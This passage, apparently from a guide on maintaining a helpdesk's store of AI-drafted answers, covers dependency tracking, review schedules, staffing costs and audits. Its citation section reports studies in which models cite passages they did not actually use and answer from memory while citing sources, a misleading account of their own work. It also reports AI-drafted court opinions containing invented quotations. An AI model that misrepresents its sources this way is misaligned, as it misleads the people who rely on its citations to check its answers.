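*Dependency tracking* means storing, with each entry, links to whatever it drew on, so that a correction can reach everything that depends on it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a version for agent memory. Adapted to a helpdesk, it would work like this:

1. When the system stores an answer, it also stores links to the entries and the versions of original sources that the answer drew on.
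2. When an officer corrects or withdraws an entry, the system follows the links forward to the answers that drew on it, then to the answers that drew on those, and so on.
3. The system stops serving all of these answers at once, before anyone starts repairing them.
4. The model redrafts each answer from sources that still stand. It starts with the answers closest to the correction, because later ones may need the new versions.
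5. An officer checks the redrafts, and only those that pass go back into service.

In the example, step 2 finds three of the answers directly and finds the mother's answer through the father's. The same steps work when the law changes. If an officer withdraws the pre-April 2026 version of the GOV.UK page, the system flags every answer that drew on it, however the one-year condition is worded.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace the idea to the *truth maintenance system* that Jon Doyle described in 1979. Doyle's program stored the reasons for each belief, and when a reason failed, it withdrew the beliefs that had no other valid reason. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions it depended on, so a program could reason about several situations at once. A helpdesk could similarly keep one answer for leave before 6 April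 2026 and another for leave after it.

Databases use the same principle to update stored summaries when the underlying data changes. *MemShift* (2026) notes that their rebuilds benefit from being deterministic, meaning the same calculation on the same data always gives the same result. But a language model may introduce a new mistake when it redrafts an answer, so step 5 is necessary.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a standard vocabulary for these links, PROV-DM, in 2013. It describes entities, the activities that produce them and the agents responsible. In a PROV-DM record, the parental leave answer would be an entity, drafting it would be an activity and the officer would be an agent. A "was derived from" link would connect the answer to each source.

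### What happens when links are missing

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test, a simulation of long chats in which an agent checks items such as software libraries and later publishes them. In one chat, a library that depends on a model signed with a security key passes its check, and the agent stores that result. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the result in its memory is still a pass, with no mention of the key.

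Their system, Tether, stores links from each result to the items it depends on. If any of those items has failed, Tether shows the result to the agent as unsettled, and the agent can run the check again. The table covers items that should have failed because of something they depended on, and gives the average number of checks across all items:

| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item |
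|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Stored results without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Stored results, all set aside after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Stored results with links (Tether) | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Giving the model more to read was a poor substitute for links. When the memory had no links, the agent published 25% of the failing items even though the model saw the whole store both when saving and when answering.

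Tether did worse when links were missing. Its memory-writing model had to infer the links from the conversation, and it missed some when the user described a dependency in a different session from the check. In that setup, the agent published 9% or 22% of the failing items, depending on which session came first. It published 1 of 370 failing items when every link was present and 40 of 81 when one was missing.

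Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in six existing memory systems, which left 70% to 94% of affected items in service after a correction, deletion or change of software. MemoRepair left none, but its design guarantees this as long as every link exists. When the researchers randomly removed links, many affected items stayed in service.

A simple formula explains why. If each link has a probability p of being missing, and the system can reach an entry only through a chain of n links, the chance of missing that entry is

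1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A chain of 19 links fits the measured results closely:

| Links missing | Affected items still in service, measured | Formula, 19 links | Formula, 2 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% | 9.8% |

The mother's reply is two steps from the original mistake. A helpdesk whose chains of reused answers are that short can tolerate a few missing links, but the risk grows as the chains get longer.

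Withdrawing an item is also much easier than repairing it. MemoRepair restored only 5% to 45% of the items it classified as repairable, depending on the test set and the type of change, and left the rest out of use. At a helpdesk, one correction could therefore give officers a long queue of answers to rewrite.

Evidence from PACMI is less favourable to tracking. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested tracking on 300 questions about facts that had changed. Without the step that follows links forward, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. But each case had only six stored records, and the model nearly always saw the new information alongside the old. Tracking should matter more in a large store, where the correction may never reach the model. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a system can find them.

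For a small store, setting aside every answer on the topic is a reasonable alternative. If the helpdesk has 15 answers about parental leave, an officer can reread them all without needing any links.

### Citations are an unreliable record of influence

A helpdesk has an advantage over Tether because it already has the list of passages its retriever gave the model. It could link each answer to all of these passages or only to the ones the model cited. The list of cited passages would be shorter, but it could include passages the model didn't use and omit some that it did.

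*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes a *correct* citation, where the source supports the statement, from a *faithful* one, where the source also influenced the statement. For example, a model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training, then cite whichever passage agrees. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

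In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models were answering from the retrieved passages or from memory. They changed a fact in the passages, usually a date, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it must have been answering from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as when they had used the passages. A standard automatic check for whether the passages supported a claim did no better than chance at telling claims made from memory apart from those based on the passages.

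Those models were fairly small, and the rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Changes to workplace rules are usually small and plausible, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to them.

Suppose a model learned the old one-year condition in training and repeats it, citing the current GOV.UK page, which is correct. Correcting the April 2025 entry won't flag this answer, because the mistake came from the model's training and the answer doesn't link to the entry.

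Uncited passages can also shape an answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) took one question with ten retrieved passages, removed each passage in turn and had the model answer again. Removing any one of seven uncited passages noticeably changed the output, while removing one of the cited passages had little effect. This is a single example, and the method counts changes in wording as influence, so most of the seven may not have affected the substance of the answer. The test also takes 11 runs per question, which is a lot for a busy helpdesk.

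The safer choice is to store a link to every passage the model received, but corrections will then flag many answers unnecessarily. Suppose each new draft has three stored entries in its context. On average, each entry then appears in the context of about three later drafts, and those drafts appear in the context of nine more. Within three steps, one correction could flag as many as 39 answers.

*TRACE* (2026) deals with this in two steps. The first broadly identifies earlier statements that may depend on the changed information, and the second checks whether the new information conflicts with each one. At the helpdesk, a reply that took only a phone number from the old entry would pass the second step. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that misjudging dependence leads to both missed and unnecessary revisions.

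Even a complete list of passages leaves out some influences. An officer who read the old entry last year may add its rule to a new draft from memory, and no link will show where the rule came from.

A correction to the store also doesn't reach people who have already acted on the answer. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes actions in the chain of links. In its example, a support agent wrongly believes that an order qualifies for a refund and pays it. When somebody later retracts that belief, the system withdraws the summaries based on it and lists the refund as an effect it can't undo. If the helpdesk kept a record of who received each answer, it could write to the father, who may have taken a week of unpaid leave when he needed one day.

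### Adding a correction or rewriting the answer

After finding the four copies, the officer could leave them unchanged and store a correction alongside them. Shepard's model used a single correction stored beside old text only about a third of the time. Shepard also tested larger numbers of updates, using questions the model answered wrongly from the old text and correctly from a corrected version. When the correction was one of 512 updates and the question required combining two facts, the model used the correction only 9% of the time. Neutral filler of similar length reduced this figure much less, so the competing updates caused most of the drop. Retrieving only the most relevant updates raised the figure to 24%.

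The model did better on questions that needed only one fact. It used the correction about 63% of the time with one update and 80% with 32, and more updates beyond that made no clear difference. These results come from one small model, and stronger models may do better.

The alternative is to rebuild. Shepard studied this for *precomputed memory*, which is a model's saved internal state after reading a set of documents. Thirteen times, he added a patient's medical record and updated the memory:

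- Training only on the new record cost about a fifteenth as much as starting again. After 13 rounds, the memory answered 37.5% of questions correctly, barely better than one that had never had an update (35%).
- Mixing in half of the earlier training material cost about half as much as starting again, and the memory answered 52% correctly.
- Starting again from scratch gave 46%, which is too close to 52% to show a real difference.

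Updates that used little compute failed because the model lost older material. A helpdesk that stores its answers as text can replace one answer without affecting the others. This mainly takes the officer's time, so rewriting the answer is the better choice there.

She should still keep the old wording. In the PACMI experiment, a system that overwrote old records got 58 of 100 questions about the past wrong, while PACMI, which kept the old records and labelled them out of date, got none wrong. The helpdesk can archive the old version with the dates when it applied, and search the archive only for questions about the past.

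### Retracted research

Science has had a similar problem for much longer. When a journal retracts a paper, it attaches a notice to it, but copies elsewhere and later papers that relied on it usually remain unchanged. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) notes that readers can still come across retracted findings in an archived copy or on a Wikipedia page.

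*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, a review of retracted papers about AI, found that 51.1% had more citations than the average for their field. That figure may include citations from before the retraction, so it doesn't show how many researchers kept citing the papers afterwards. The review also lists reasons why papers are still cited after retraction, including unclear marking, hard-to-find notices, poor database indexing and slow retractions.

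AI systems can pass on retracted findings too. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots, all now old, with one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was the best at working out which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have used fewer retracted papers because it didn't find them, rather than because it was better at recognising retractions.

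Scientific papers list their sources, and databases can show which later papers cite a retracted one. But journals don't routinely recheck all of those papers, so the citation links alone don't correct the errors. A helpdesk that stores links between its answers and their sources also has to decide who will recheck the answers flagged when a source is corrected.

### Two withdrawn court opinions

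Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after litigants found serious errors in them. According to Reuters (2025), both judges later told the Senate that their staff had used AI and that the rulings had not gone through the usual review.

One was an opinion by Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, in a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the dates from the court record in a letter to Neals. The court issued the opinion on 30 June. On 22 July, the defendants' lawyers reported that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals had the opinion removed the next day and issued a new one on 19 August.

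The first opinion was public for 23 days. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, published the day after the removal, reports that lawyers in another securities case had already cited the opinion as supplemental authority, a recent ruling that one side brings to a judge's attention after filing its main arguments. The citation shows that a litigant relied on the opinion, but not that another judge did.

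The other ruling, by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and that the court had published an early draft by mistake on 20 July. He replaced it three days later, so it was public for a much shorter time than the first ruling. None of these letters or reports mentions anyone citing the draft in another case.

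Wingate removed the draft from public view so that nobody would cite it in future cases, but a copy remains in the court file, attached to a motion. Grassley wanted both original rulings back on the public record to preserve a clear history. He also objected that Neals's new opinion didn't mention the old one. A lawyer who found a citation to the June opinion could read the new version without learning that the court had withdrawn the original or what had been wrong with it.

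Both concerns apply to an answer base. If the old parental leave entry stays searchable, the model may use it again. If the helpdesk deletes it, an officer who follows a link from the father's reply will find nothing to explain the mistake. The helpdesk can remove the old text from search and leave a short notice at the same link, giving the date of withdrawal, the missing exceptions and the location of the corrected answer.

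## Scheduling re-review, expiry and deletion

Nothing prompted the benefits officer to check the parental leave entry when the law changed, so she didn't correct it until five months later, in September 2026. A maintenance routine has to specify which entries staff check, when they check them, and what the system does with an entry that nobody has checked in time.

### How often to check an entry

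The half-life formula leads directly to a review interval. To keep the chance that an entry is outdated below a limit ε (epsilon), staff need to recheck it within

T = h × log₂(1 / (1 − ε))

With a half-life of one year and a limit of 10%, log₂(1/0.9) is 0.152, so T is about 55 days. With a half-life of eight years, T is nearly 15 months.

The limit applies to the last day before a review. The average over the whole cycle is lower:

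average outdated = 1 − (1 − 2^(−T/h)) × h / (0.69 × T)

With a two-year half-life and yearly reviews, the share of outdated answers climbs from zero to 29% before each review and averages about 15%. Six-monthly reviews lower the average to about 8% and quarterly reviews to about 4%, so halving the average takes roughly twice as many reviews.

The half-life is too long to use as an expiry date, because half of the entries are outdated by then. Mansoor and colleagues compared FreshCache with a version that had the same half-lives but a fixed expiry time instead of a risk limit. After 24 hours, 23.1% of the fixed version's reuses involved a page that had changed, compared with 3.3% for FreshCache. The two avoided almost the same share of web searches (99% and 98%).

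### Why a review must go back to the original source

These formulas assume that a review catches every outdated entry. Suppose the officer had checked the April 2025 entry by comparing it with the reply that the helpdesk sent in July 2026 to the man four months into his job. Both include the one-year condition because the reply was based on the entry, so she would have confirmed the entry and given it a new check date. Comparing an entry with a reply based on it can't show that the entry is outdated.

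If reviewers catch only a share d of the outdated entries, the share outdated just before each review settles at

(1 − s) / (1 − s × (1 − d)), where s = 2^(−T/h)

If entries have a two-year half-life and are reviewed quarterly, reviewers who catch 35% of outdated entries leave an average of 17% outdated, compared with 4% if they catch them all. A yearly review that catches every outdated entry leaves an average of 15%, with a quarter as many reviews. So if staff are short of time, they should check fewer entries properly, against the current version of the source, rather than skim them all.

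### Fixed dates, source changes and demand

A fixed review date is the easiest rule to run. It needs no links between entries and sources, and it eventually reaches every entry. But most reviews find nothing wrong, and if the law changes the day after a review, the error lasts until the next review.

Staff can instead review an entry when its original source changes. If the date of a change is known, as in April 2026, they can set an expiry date in advance. For unannounced changes, the helpdesk needs software that monitors the source pages. The method that takes the least computing work is to ask the web server whether a page has changed since the last visit, but when Mansoor and colleagues tried this on live websites, only 11.3% of servers gave the "not modified" reply the method needs. So the software will usually have to download the page and compare the text. It will also raise false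 alarms, since most page changes don't affect the answer, and it will miss a rule that moves to a new page.

Neither approach considers how much damage an outdated entry would do. Suppose a review takes r minutes, the system uses the entry u times a year, and each outdated answer costs somebody c minutes. Reviewing takes r/T minutes a year. For short intervals, the average outdated share is about 0.35 × T/h, so outdated answers cost about u × c × 0.35 × T/h minutes a year. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

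T = √(r × h / (0.35 × u × c))

If a review takes ten minutes, entries have a two-year half-life and each outdated answer wastes an hour, an entry used 32 times a year needs a review about every two months, and one used twice a year about every eight months. Review frequency rises with the square root of traffic and of harm, so an entry with four times the traffic or four times the harm needs reviewing only twice as often.

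These methods work best together. Source changes should trigger most reviews, and staff should first check the entries that get the most traffic or could do the most harm. Reviews on a fixed date catch changes that the monitoring missed.

### Review by the people who reuse an answer

Customer support teams had to keep stored answers correct long before they had language models. A well-known method is Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), which comes from the Consortium for Service Innovation, a non-profit association. KCS draws on more than thirty years of the members' experience, according to the Consortium's *Knowledge-Centered Success*.

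KCS relies on use instead of dates to prompt re-review. Under its rule that "reuse is review", a support worker who uses an article to solve somebody's problem is responsible for the article's quality at that moment. According to the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 2.2*, a worker who finds a mistake should fix it if she is trained and confident. Otherwise she should flag the article, which should bring it to a specialist's attention.

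This approach is meant to reduce costs. An earlier edition of the guide, the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 4.1*, estimates that up to 80% of articles are rarely or never reused and argues that nobody can predict which ones will be reused. It calls reviewing every new article "a huge waste of time and money".

A support worker who applies an article to a real case soon learns whether the advice worked. Popular articles also get many checks. If each person who uses an outdated article has a 5% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one person notices is about 10% after two uses and 81% after 32. This assumes people notice independently, which they may not if they all remember the same old rule.

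### What changes when a model does the reusing

When a semantic cache sends a stored answer, no staff member reads it, so the answer may be used 32 times without being checked. When a model writes a new draft from the stored answer, an officer may read the draft without seeing the stored answer. Even if she corrects the draft, the stored answer stays the same unless she or the system updates it too.

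KCS also relies on the people who receive the answers to report errors. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 2.1* says they are "very quick to point out" articles that don't work. That is plausible for instructions on installing a VPN, which either work or don't. But an employee who is wrongly told that she doesn't yet qualify for parental leave has no reason to question the answer.

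The Consortium for Service Innovation's recent statements about AI are mostly about why AI needs KCS. In April 2026 it renamed the method Knowledge-Centered Success, and its *From Service to Success* called the method "a prerequisite for making AI viable at scale", partly because outdated content makes AI tools unreliable. The argument is reasonable, though the Consortium has an interest in making it because it certifies people in the method.

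The Consortium for Service Innovation has said less about who reviews articles when a model reuses them. Its *Practice 1* acknowledges that automation is having "a huge impact" on how organisations reuse articles, and asks them to define a way to show which articles have been used. *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?* extends this to use by machines, and promises guidance within the next year on the "care and feeding of AI tools". *Knowledge-Powered AI* reports that organisations are still discussing ownership and review of AI-written content.

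In what KCS calls the *Evolve Loop*, specialists look for patterns across the whole collection, while the *Solve Loop* is the work of answering individual requests. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *The Next Era of KCS* quotes a practitioner, Matt Seaman, who considers the Evolve Loop the most important part of KCS now because it is where organisations can manage AI agents and what they produce. Relying on the Evolve Loop for checking would move it from the moment of use to a separate job, which is the dedicated quality work that KCS was designed to avoid.

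A helpdesk can keep the useful part of the rule by counting a use as a review only when an officer compared the entry with its original source. All other uses should bring the next review forward, because they increase the number of people an error could reach.

### Living guidelines in medicine

Medicine has tried the opposite approach, assigning people to watch for changes. Developers of a *living guideline* update it continually, one recommendation at a time, instead of rewriting the whole document every few years. *Living evidence and guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), recommends this for topics that are important, uncertain and likely to see new evidence soon. Other recommendations in the same guideline can stay on a slower schedule.

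The NHMRC generally recommends searching for new research every three to six months, but the frequency varies with the subject. According to *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*, developers searched daily for COVID-19 at the height of the pandemic and search every three months for stroke. Results from NICE, the UK guideline body, support different schedules within one guideline. McFarlane and colleagues found that COVID-19 recommendations on treatments other than drugs lasted a median of 775 days, more than twice as long as those on drugs.

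Developers also save work by deciding in advance what will justify an update. If a new study probably won't change a recommendation, the NHMRC suggests putting it on a watch list and adding it later. A helpdesk could do the same with source changes, so that a reworded heading doesn't start a full review.

Each update to a living guideline takes less work than a traditional one, but there are more of them. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* (Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues, 2024) surveyed developers and users of Australia's stroke guidelines, which contain more than 300 recommendations. Of the 41 developers who answered a question about workload, 23 said the living approach had increased it, while four said it had decreased because each update was smaller. Among users who responded, 69% said they trusted the guidelines more than the earlier static versions. However, only about 1%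 of the mailing list answered the user survey, and those who did were probably keener than most.

Australia's COVID-19 guidelines show how much support such a routine can need. Greg Hunt, then health minister, announced A$1.5 million for them, and the National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce reported that more than 200 clinicians volunteered their time. *Living methods for living guidelines* reports that government funding stopped at the end of 2022, and that the team then added new evidence only if it was likely to change a recommendation's direction or certainty. *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* (McDonald and Turner, 2024) reports that the guidelines had over 200 recommendations and daily monitoring until they were retired in August 2023.

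Other teams kept the label "living" without updating their reviews. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 reviews that were supposed to be living. By June 2023, 13 had never had an update and only four had had more than one. Six teams had announced a fixed update schedule of four to six months, and one kept to it. For the 16 treatment and prevention reviews still described as living, the researchers found 241 relevant trials, 119 of which were missing from the reviews.

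A missing trial doesn't make a review wrong, and the review authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed believed that their conclusions still held. But half of the 12 reviews that were updated reported changed conclusions. The interviewees attributed missed updates to editorial delays, lost funding and fading commitment as the pandemic eased and their normal work resumed. One said that her review no longer needed updates, but she had no way to tell readers.

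Keeping up with re-review is possible. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a review with monthly searches and three full updates in two years. Still, a helpdesk should expect to miss some review dates. If a date is only a reminder, the system will keep serving the entry after staff miss it. If it is an *expiry date*, the system stops serving the entry until somebody checks it, so staff shortages lead to slower answers instead of outdated ones.

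Staff should set that date when they approve the entry, while they have the source open. The NHMRC's *Updating* (2024) tells guideline groups to set review dates and thresholds for change during development, even if the updates are not yet funded. The system should also withdraw an entry as soon as an officer decides it needs changing. At NICE, updated wording appeared an average of 29 days after the decision to change it.

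### When to store nothing

Some answers go out of date so quickly that storing them saves no time. If an answer has a half-life of three months, an officer has to recheck it every two weeks to stay within a 10% limit. An entry used 32 times a year comes up about 1.2 times in that time. If each use saves six minutes and each review takes ten, the helpdesk loses time even on this fairly popular question.

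For such questions, the model should write a new answer from the original sources each time. FreshCache does this once a stored answer passes its 10% limit. Mansoor and colleagues set looser limits for reusing the material behind the answer: 20% for the list of relevant web pages and 35% for saved copies of those pages. The system never stores answers about traffic, weather and other live conditions.

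A helpdesk could likewise save the question and the links to the right GOV.UK sections without saving the answer. This would preserve the officer's work in finding those sections, and her old wording couldn't mislead anyone. It would also suit answers that depend on an employee's own hours or length of service, and answers about a policy only a few weeks old.

Writing a new answer each time also has drawbacks. The model can make a new mistake, two employees may get differently worded answers, and somebody may have to check each draft. A new answer can still be wrong if its source is out of date, for example if nobody has updated the staff handbook.

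### A staffing budget for 5,000 entries

All this checking might take more time than the stored answers save. Whether it does depends on the numbers, so take a helpdesk with 5,000 entries that answer 40,000 questions a year, and assume the following:

- The 1,000 most popular entries answer 32,000 questions (32 each), and the other 4,000 answer 8,000 (two each). This follows the KCS rule of thumb that 20% of articles solve 80% of the issues.
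- The half-life is two years, and reviewers catch every outdated entry.
- Checking an entry against its source takes 10 minutes. If it is outdated, rewriting it and dealing with its copies takes another 20.
- Without a store, the model would draft every answer from original sources, and an officer would spend six minutes checking each draft.

In the last two plans below, the system reuses only the popular entries, and the model drafts new answers to the other 8,000 questions. The last plan assumes that staff deal with each source change within two weeks and that one change in five affects the answer, a rate close to what Mansoor and colleagues found for policy facts.

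| Plan | Staff hours a year | Outdated answers sent | Worthwhile if an outdated answer costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 4,000 | 0 | – |
| Review every entry yearly | 1,320 | 6,200 | 26 minutes |
| Review every entry six-monthly | 2,200 | 3,300 | 33 minutes |
| Popular entries only, reviewed quarterly | 1,580 | 1,350 | 1.8 hours |
| Popular entries only, reviewed when sources change | 1,200 | 430 | 6.6 hours |

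Answering without a store takes two and a half full-time officers, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year. Every plan for maintaining a store takes fewer, so keeping one saves staff time.

That leaves out the time employees lose to outdated answers. With yearly reviews, the store saves 2,680 staff hours but sends 6,200 outdated answers. If each of those wastes more than 26 minutes of somebody's time on average, the organisation as a whole loses time. An employee who postpones leave because of a rule that no longer exists could easily lose more than that. Reviewing everything twice as often barely helps, because most of the extra work goes into entries that hardly anyone uses.

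For those entries, the objection that review takes too much time is right. An entry used twice a year saves 12 minutes a year, while a yearly review takes about 16, including the occasional rewrite. Each popular entry saves 192 minutes a year, while its quarterly reviews take about 47 in total.

Reviewing entries when their sources change looks best, but it depends on good monitoring. If the monitoring missed a fifth of the changes that matter and a yearly check caught those, the plan would take about 1,360 hours, and 4.4% of the answers from popular entries would be outdated. Quarterly reviews would leave about as many answers outdated and take slightly more work.

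The result also depends heavily on how long a fresh draft takes to check. If checking took two minutes instead of six, answering without a store would take about 1,330 hours, and a store with every entry reviewed yearly would save almost no time. If nobody checked the fresh drafts at all, the store would save only the cost of running the model. In the AWS test of a semantic cache, that cost was less than a tenth of a cent per question, which would be under $30 a year for the 32,000 popular questions. One day of an officer's time costs more than that, so the remaining reasons to keep the store would be speed, consistency and any errors that the original reviewers had caught.

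### What to do with rarely used entries

KCS advises against deleting old articles just to make the collection smaller. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.3* argues that age and size shouldn't matter if searches return relevant results, and that an old article can be especially valuable when the people who knew the answer have left. It suggests deciding what to archive based on when an article was last viewed and last used, whether the product is still supported, and the advice of people who know the subject.

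That argument is strongest for knowledge that exists nowhere else, such as a repair an engineer worked out years ago. It is weaker for an answer drawn entirely from GOV.UK, because the model can write that answer again from the current page. Removing such answers from service should do little harm, just as deleting rarely used records did little harm to Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent.

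Before retiring a rarely used entry, staff should check whether it contains anything that isn't in an original source. If it does, such as an agreement to let all parents take single days, they should add that to the staff handbook before retiring the entry.

An answer that is rarely used now may be in high demand later. Questions about redundancy pay, for example, may be rare for years and then arrive by the hundred in one week. An archived answer could be badly out of date by then, so staff should check it against the current sources before restoring it.

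Several little-used duplicates may together answer a popular question. Technique 5.3 recommends merging the newer article into the older one, to preserve its history and full count of uses. A helpdesk can then see the question's total traffic and review the merged entry as often as that traffic warrants. Until that review, the merged entry should keep the earliest check date of the original entries.

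## Auditing the answer base and assigning responsibility

A helpdesk that keeps to its review schedule still needs to check whether the schedule works. User ratings can stay level while the answer base gets worse, because employees often can't tell that an answer is wrong. Scores on a fixed set of test questions can also stay level, as accuracy did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues while AI-written articles took over the search results. The answer key for the test questions also goes out of date. A key written in April 2025 would still list the one-year condition as correct, so the helpdesk would lose a point for updating the entry.

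Four audits can show what these figures miss.

### Checking a random sample

The most direct audit compares stored entries with original sources:

1. A program picks 150 entries at random. If staff chose them, they would tend to pick topics they know.
2. The program hides each entry's approval date, reviewer and past comments, so that the auditor can't defer to a colleague.
3. An officer who did not approve the entry finds the current original source herself. She lists the conditions and exceptions that the answer needs, and only then reads the entry.
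4. After she has judged the entry, she opens its provenance record and notes whether a bad entry was wrong when approved or went out of date later.

If a share p of the store is bad, the chance that 150 random entries include no bad ones is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. For p = 2%, that is just under 5%. A clean sample of 150 therefore supports a true rate below about 2% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer:

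| Entries checked, none bad | True rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Finding one bad entry in a sample of 150 raises the limit to about 3.1%. The size of the store makes almost no difference, so a sample of 150 is about as informative for a store of 50,000 entries as for one of 5,000. Checking 150 entries at ten minutes each takes 25 hours.

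The calculation assumes that the auditor finds every error. If she finds only 35% of them, as reviewers did in some experiments, a sample in which she finds no errors supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below 5.7%. To miss fewer errors, she starts from the source rather than the entry.

Small audits are also poor at detecting gradual change. Two audits of 150 entries would usually reveal a rise from 2% to 10%. To detect a rise from 5% to 8% reliably, the helpdesk would need to check about 1,000 entries each time.

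### Sampling by entry or by traffic

In the helpdesk with 5,000 entries, 1,000 popular entries answer 32,000 questions a year and the other 4,000 answer 8,000. If 2% of the popular entries and 20% of the others are bad, a random sample of entries will show that about 16% of the store is bad, while a random sample of the answers sent to employees will show that about 6% of those are bad.

The helpdesk can use the entry figure to see how much repair work is waiting and what could surface if people started asking about a neglected topic. The traffic figure measures how often employees are misled now.

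Sampling sent answers is much better than sampling stored entries at finding a single bad entry that many people use. If an entry is used to answer 2,000 questions a year, or 5% of the traffic, a sample of 150 sent answers will almost certainly include it, while a sample of 150 entries has a 3% chance of doing so.

A traffic sample can also reveal false hits if the auditor sees the question and knows who asked it. The entry that gives 28 days' holiday passes an entry audit because it is correct for the full-time employee who first asked. The auditor will notice the problem only if she sees that the system sent it to someone who works three days a week.

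A helpdesk with limited time could sample traffic every quarter and entries once a year. It should report the two results separately, because their average doesn't describe anything.

### Answering with and without the answer base

Even a store with some bad entries might improve answers overall. To find out, the helpdesk can compare the system with and without its store, much as *Learning on the Job* (2026) compares a baseline agent with versions that learned from two grades of feedback:

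1. Pick 300 recent questions at random.
2. Have the same model answer each question twice, once with the answer base and once with original sources only. Save neither answer.
3. Shuffle the answers and hide which is which.
4. Have an officer mark each answer against the original sources.
5. Count the questions where only one of the two answers was right.

Suppose a model answers 300 questions twice, once with the store and once without it. Both answers are right for 270 questions and both are wrong for nine. Of the other 21, the model gets five right only with the store and 16 right only without it. If the store made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3% of the time, so the store is probably lowering the model's accuracy.

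The individual cases are useful too. The five may depend on something an officer knew, such as an agreement to let parents take single days, which belongs in the staff handbook. The helpdesk should be able to trace the 16 to particular bad entries. If it repeats the test every few months and the balance shifts against the store, the store is probably getting worse relative to the original sources, since a better model would tend to improve both sets of answers.

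The same method can test whether a correction has worked. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a correction as successful only if it also applies to later questions with the same meaning, even when they are worded differently. After correcting the parental leave entry, the helpdesk should ask the model about single days off in several ways. It should also ask the mother's broader question about her son's hospital visits, because the answer ought to mention parental leave if the correction has worked.

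### Planting errors in the review queue

To measure its reviewers' catch rate, the helpdesk can plant known errors among the drafts:

1. Staff copy past questions with correct answers and put one error in each copy. They might change a number, bring back an old rule, delete an exception or repeat a mistake from a stored entry.
2. They give each copy a hidden identifier and keep the list outside the review system.
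3. The system mixes the copies into the queue, at a rate of about one in every 100 drafts.
4. Whatever the reviewer decides, the system keeps the planted draft out of the answer base and never sends it to an employee.
5. At the end of each day, someone checks the store against the list to confirm that no planted draft got in.
6. The reviewer then learns which planted errors she missed.

A helpdesk that reviews 8,000 drafts a year would plant 80 errors. Suppose reviewers catch 32 of them, a catch rate (d) of 40%. If they also correct real errors in 3% of drafts, the draft error rate (e) is 3% divided by 0.4, or 7.5%, so they miss errors in 4.5% of drafts. With 80 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 30% and 51%, so the share of drafts with missed errors could be between about 3% and 7%.

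If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate overstates the share of real errors that reviewers catch. Wrong numbers and missing exceptions need separate counts, since reviewers may catch many of one kind and few of the other.

Planting more errors gives a more precise figure, but it may also change how reviewers work, because they tend to find more errors when errors are common. A helpdesk that approves only ten new answers a week and plants one error per 100 answers would collect about five results a year. It would have to plant more and treat the result as optimistic.

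Reviewers should know that the helpdesk plants errors, but not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to rank reviewers, because with ten reviewers, each would see only about eight planted errors a year, far too few to distinguish care from luck.

### Tracking self-authored passages

The fourth audit needs no expert time once the system is set up. Each passage is labelled as an original source or an AI draft, and the system logs which passages it retrieves and cites for each answer. Every month it calculates the self-authored share of stored, retrieved and cited passages, using the pool, exposure and citation rates that Yu and colleagues defined. A draft that an officer lightly edited should still count as self-authored.

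Suppose that over a year, self-authored material rises from 20% to 30% of the store, from 25% to 55% of retrieved passages and from 30% to 60% of citations. Most of the change comes from retrieval, so the helpdesk should check how the system ranks passages. If the retrieved share had stayed at 25% while the cited share doubled, it would be better to check the labels and the model's instructions.

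The helpdesk should also count answers for which the system retrieved no original source, because the model then had nothing it could use to correct errors in the stored answers. This count is more reliable than one based on citations, since models don't always cite the passages that influenced them.

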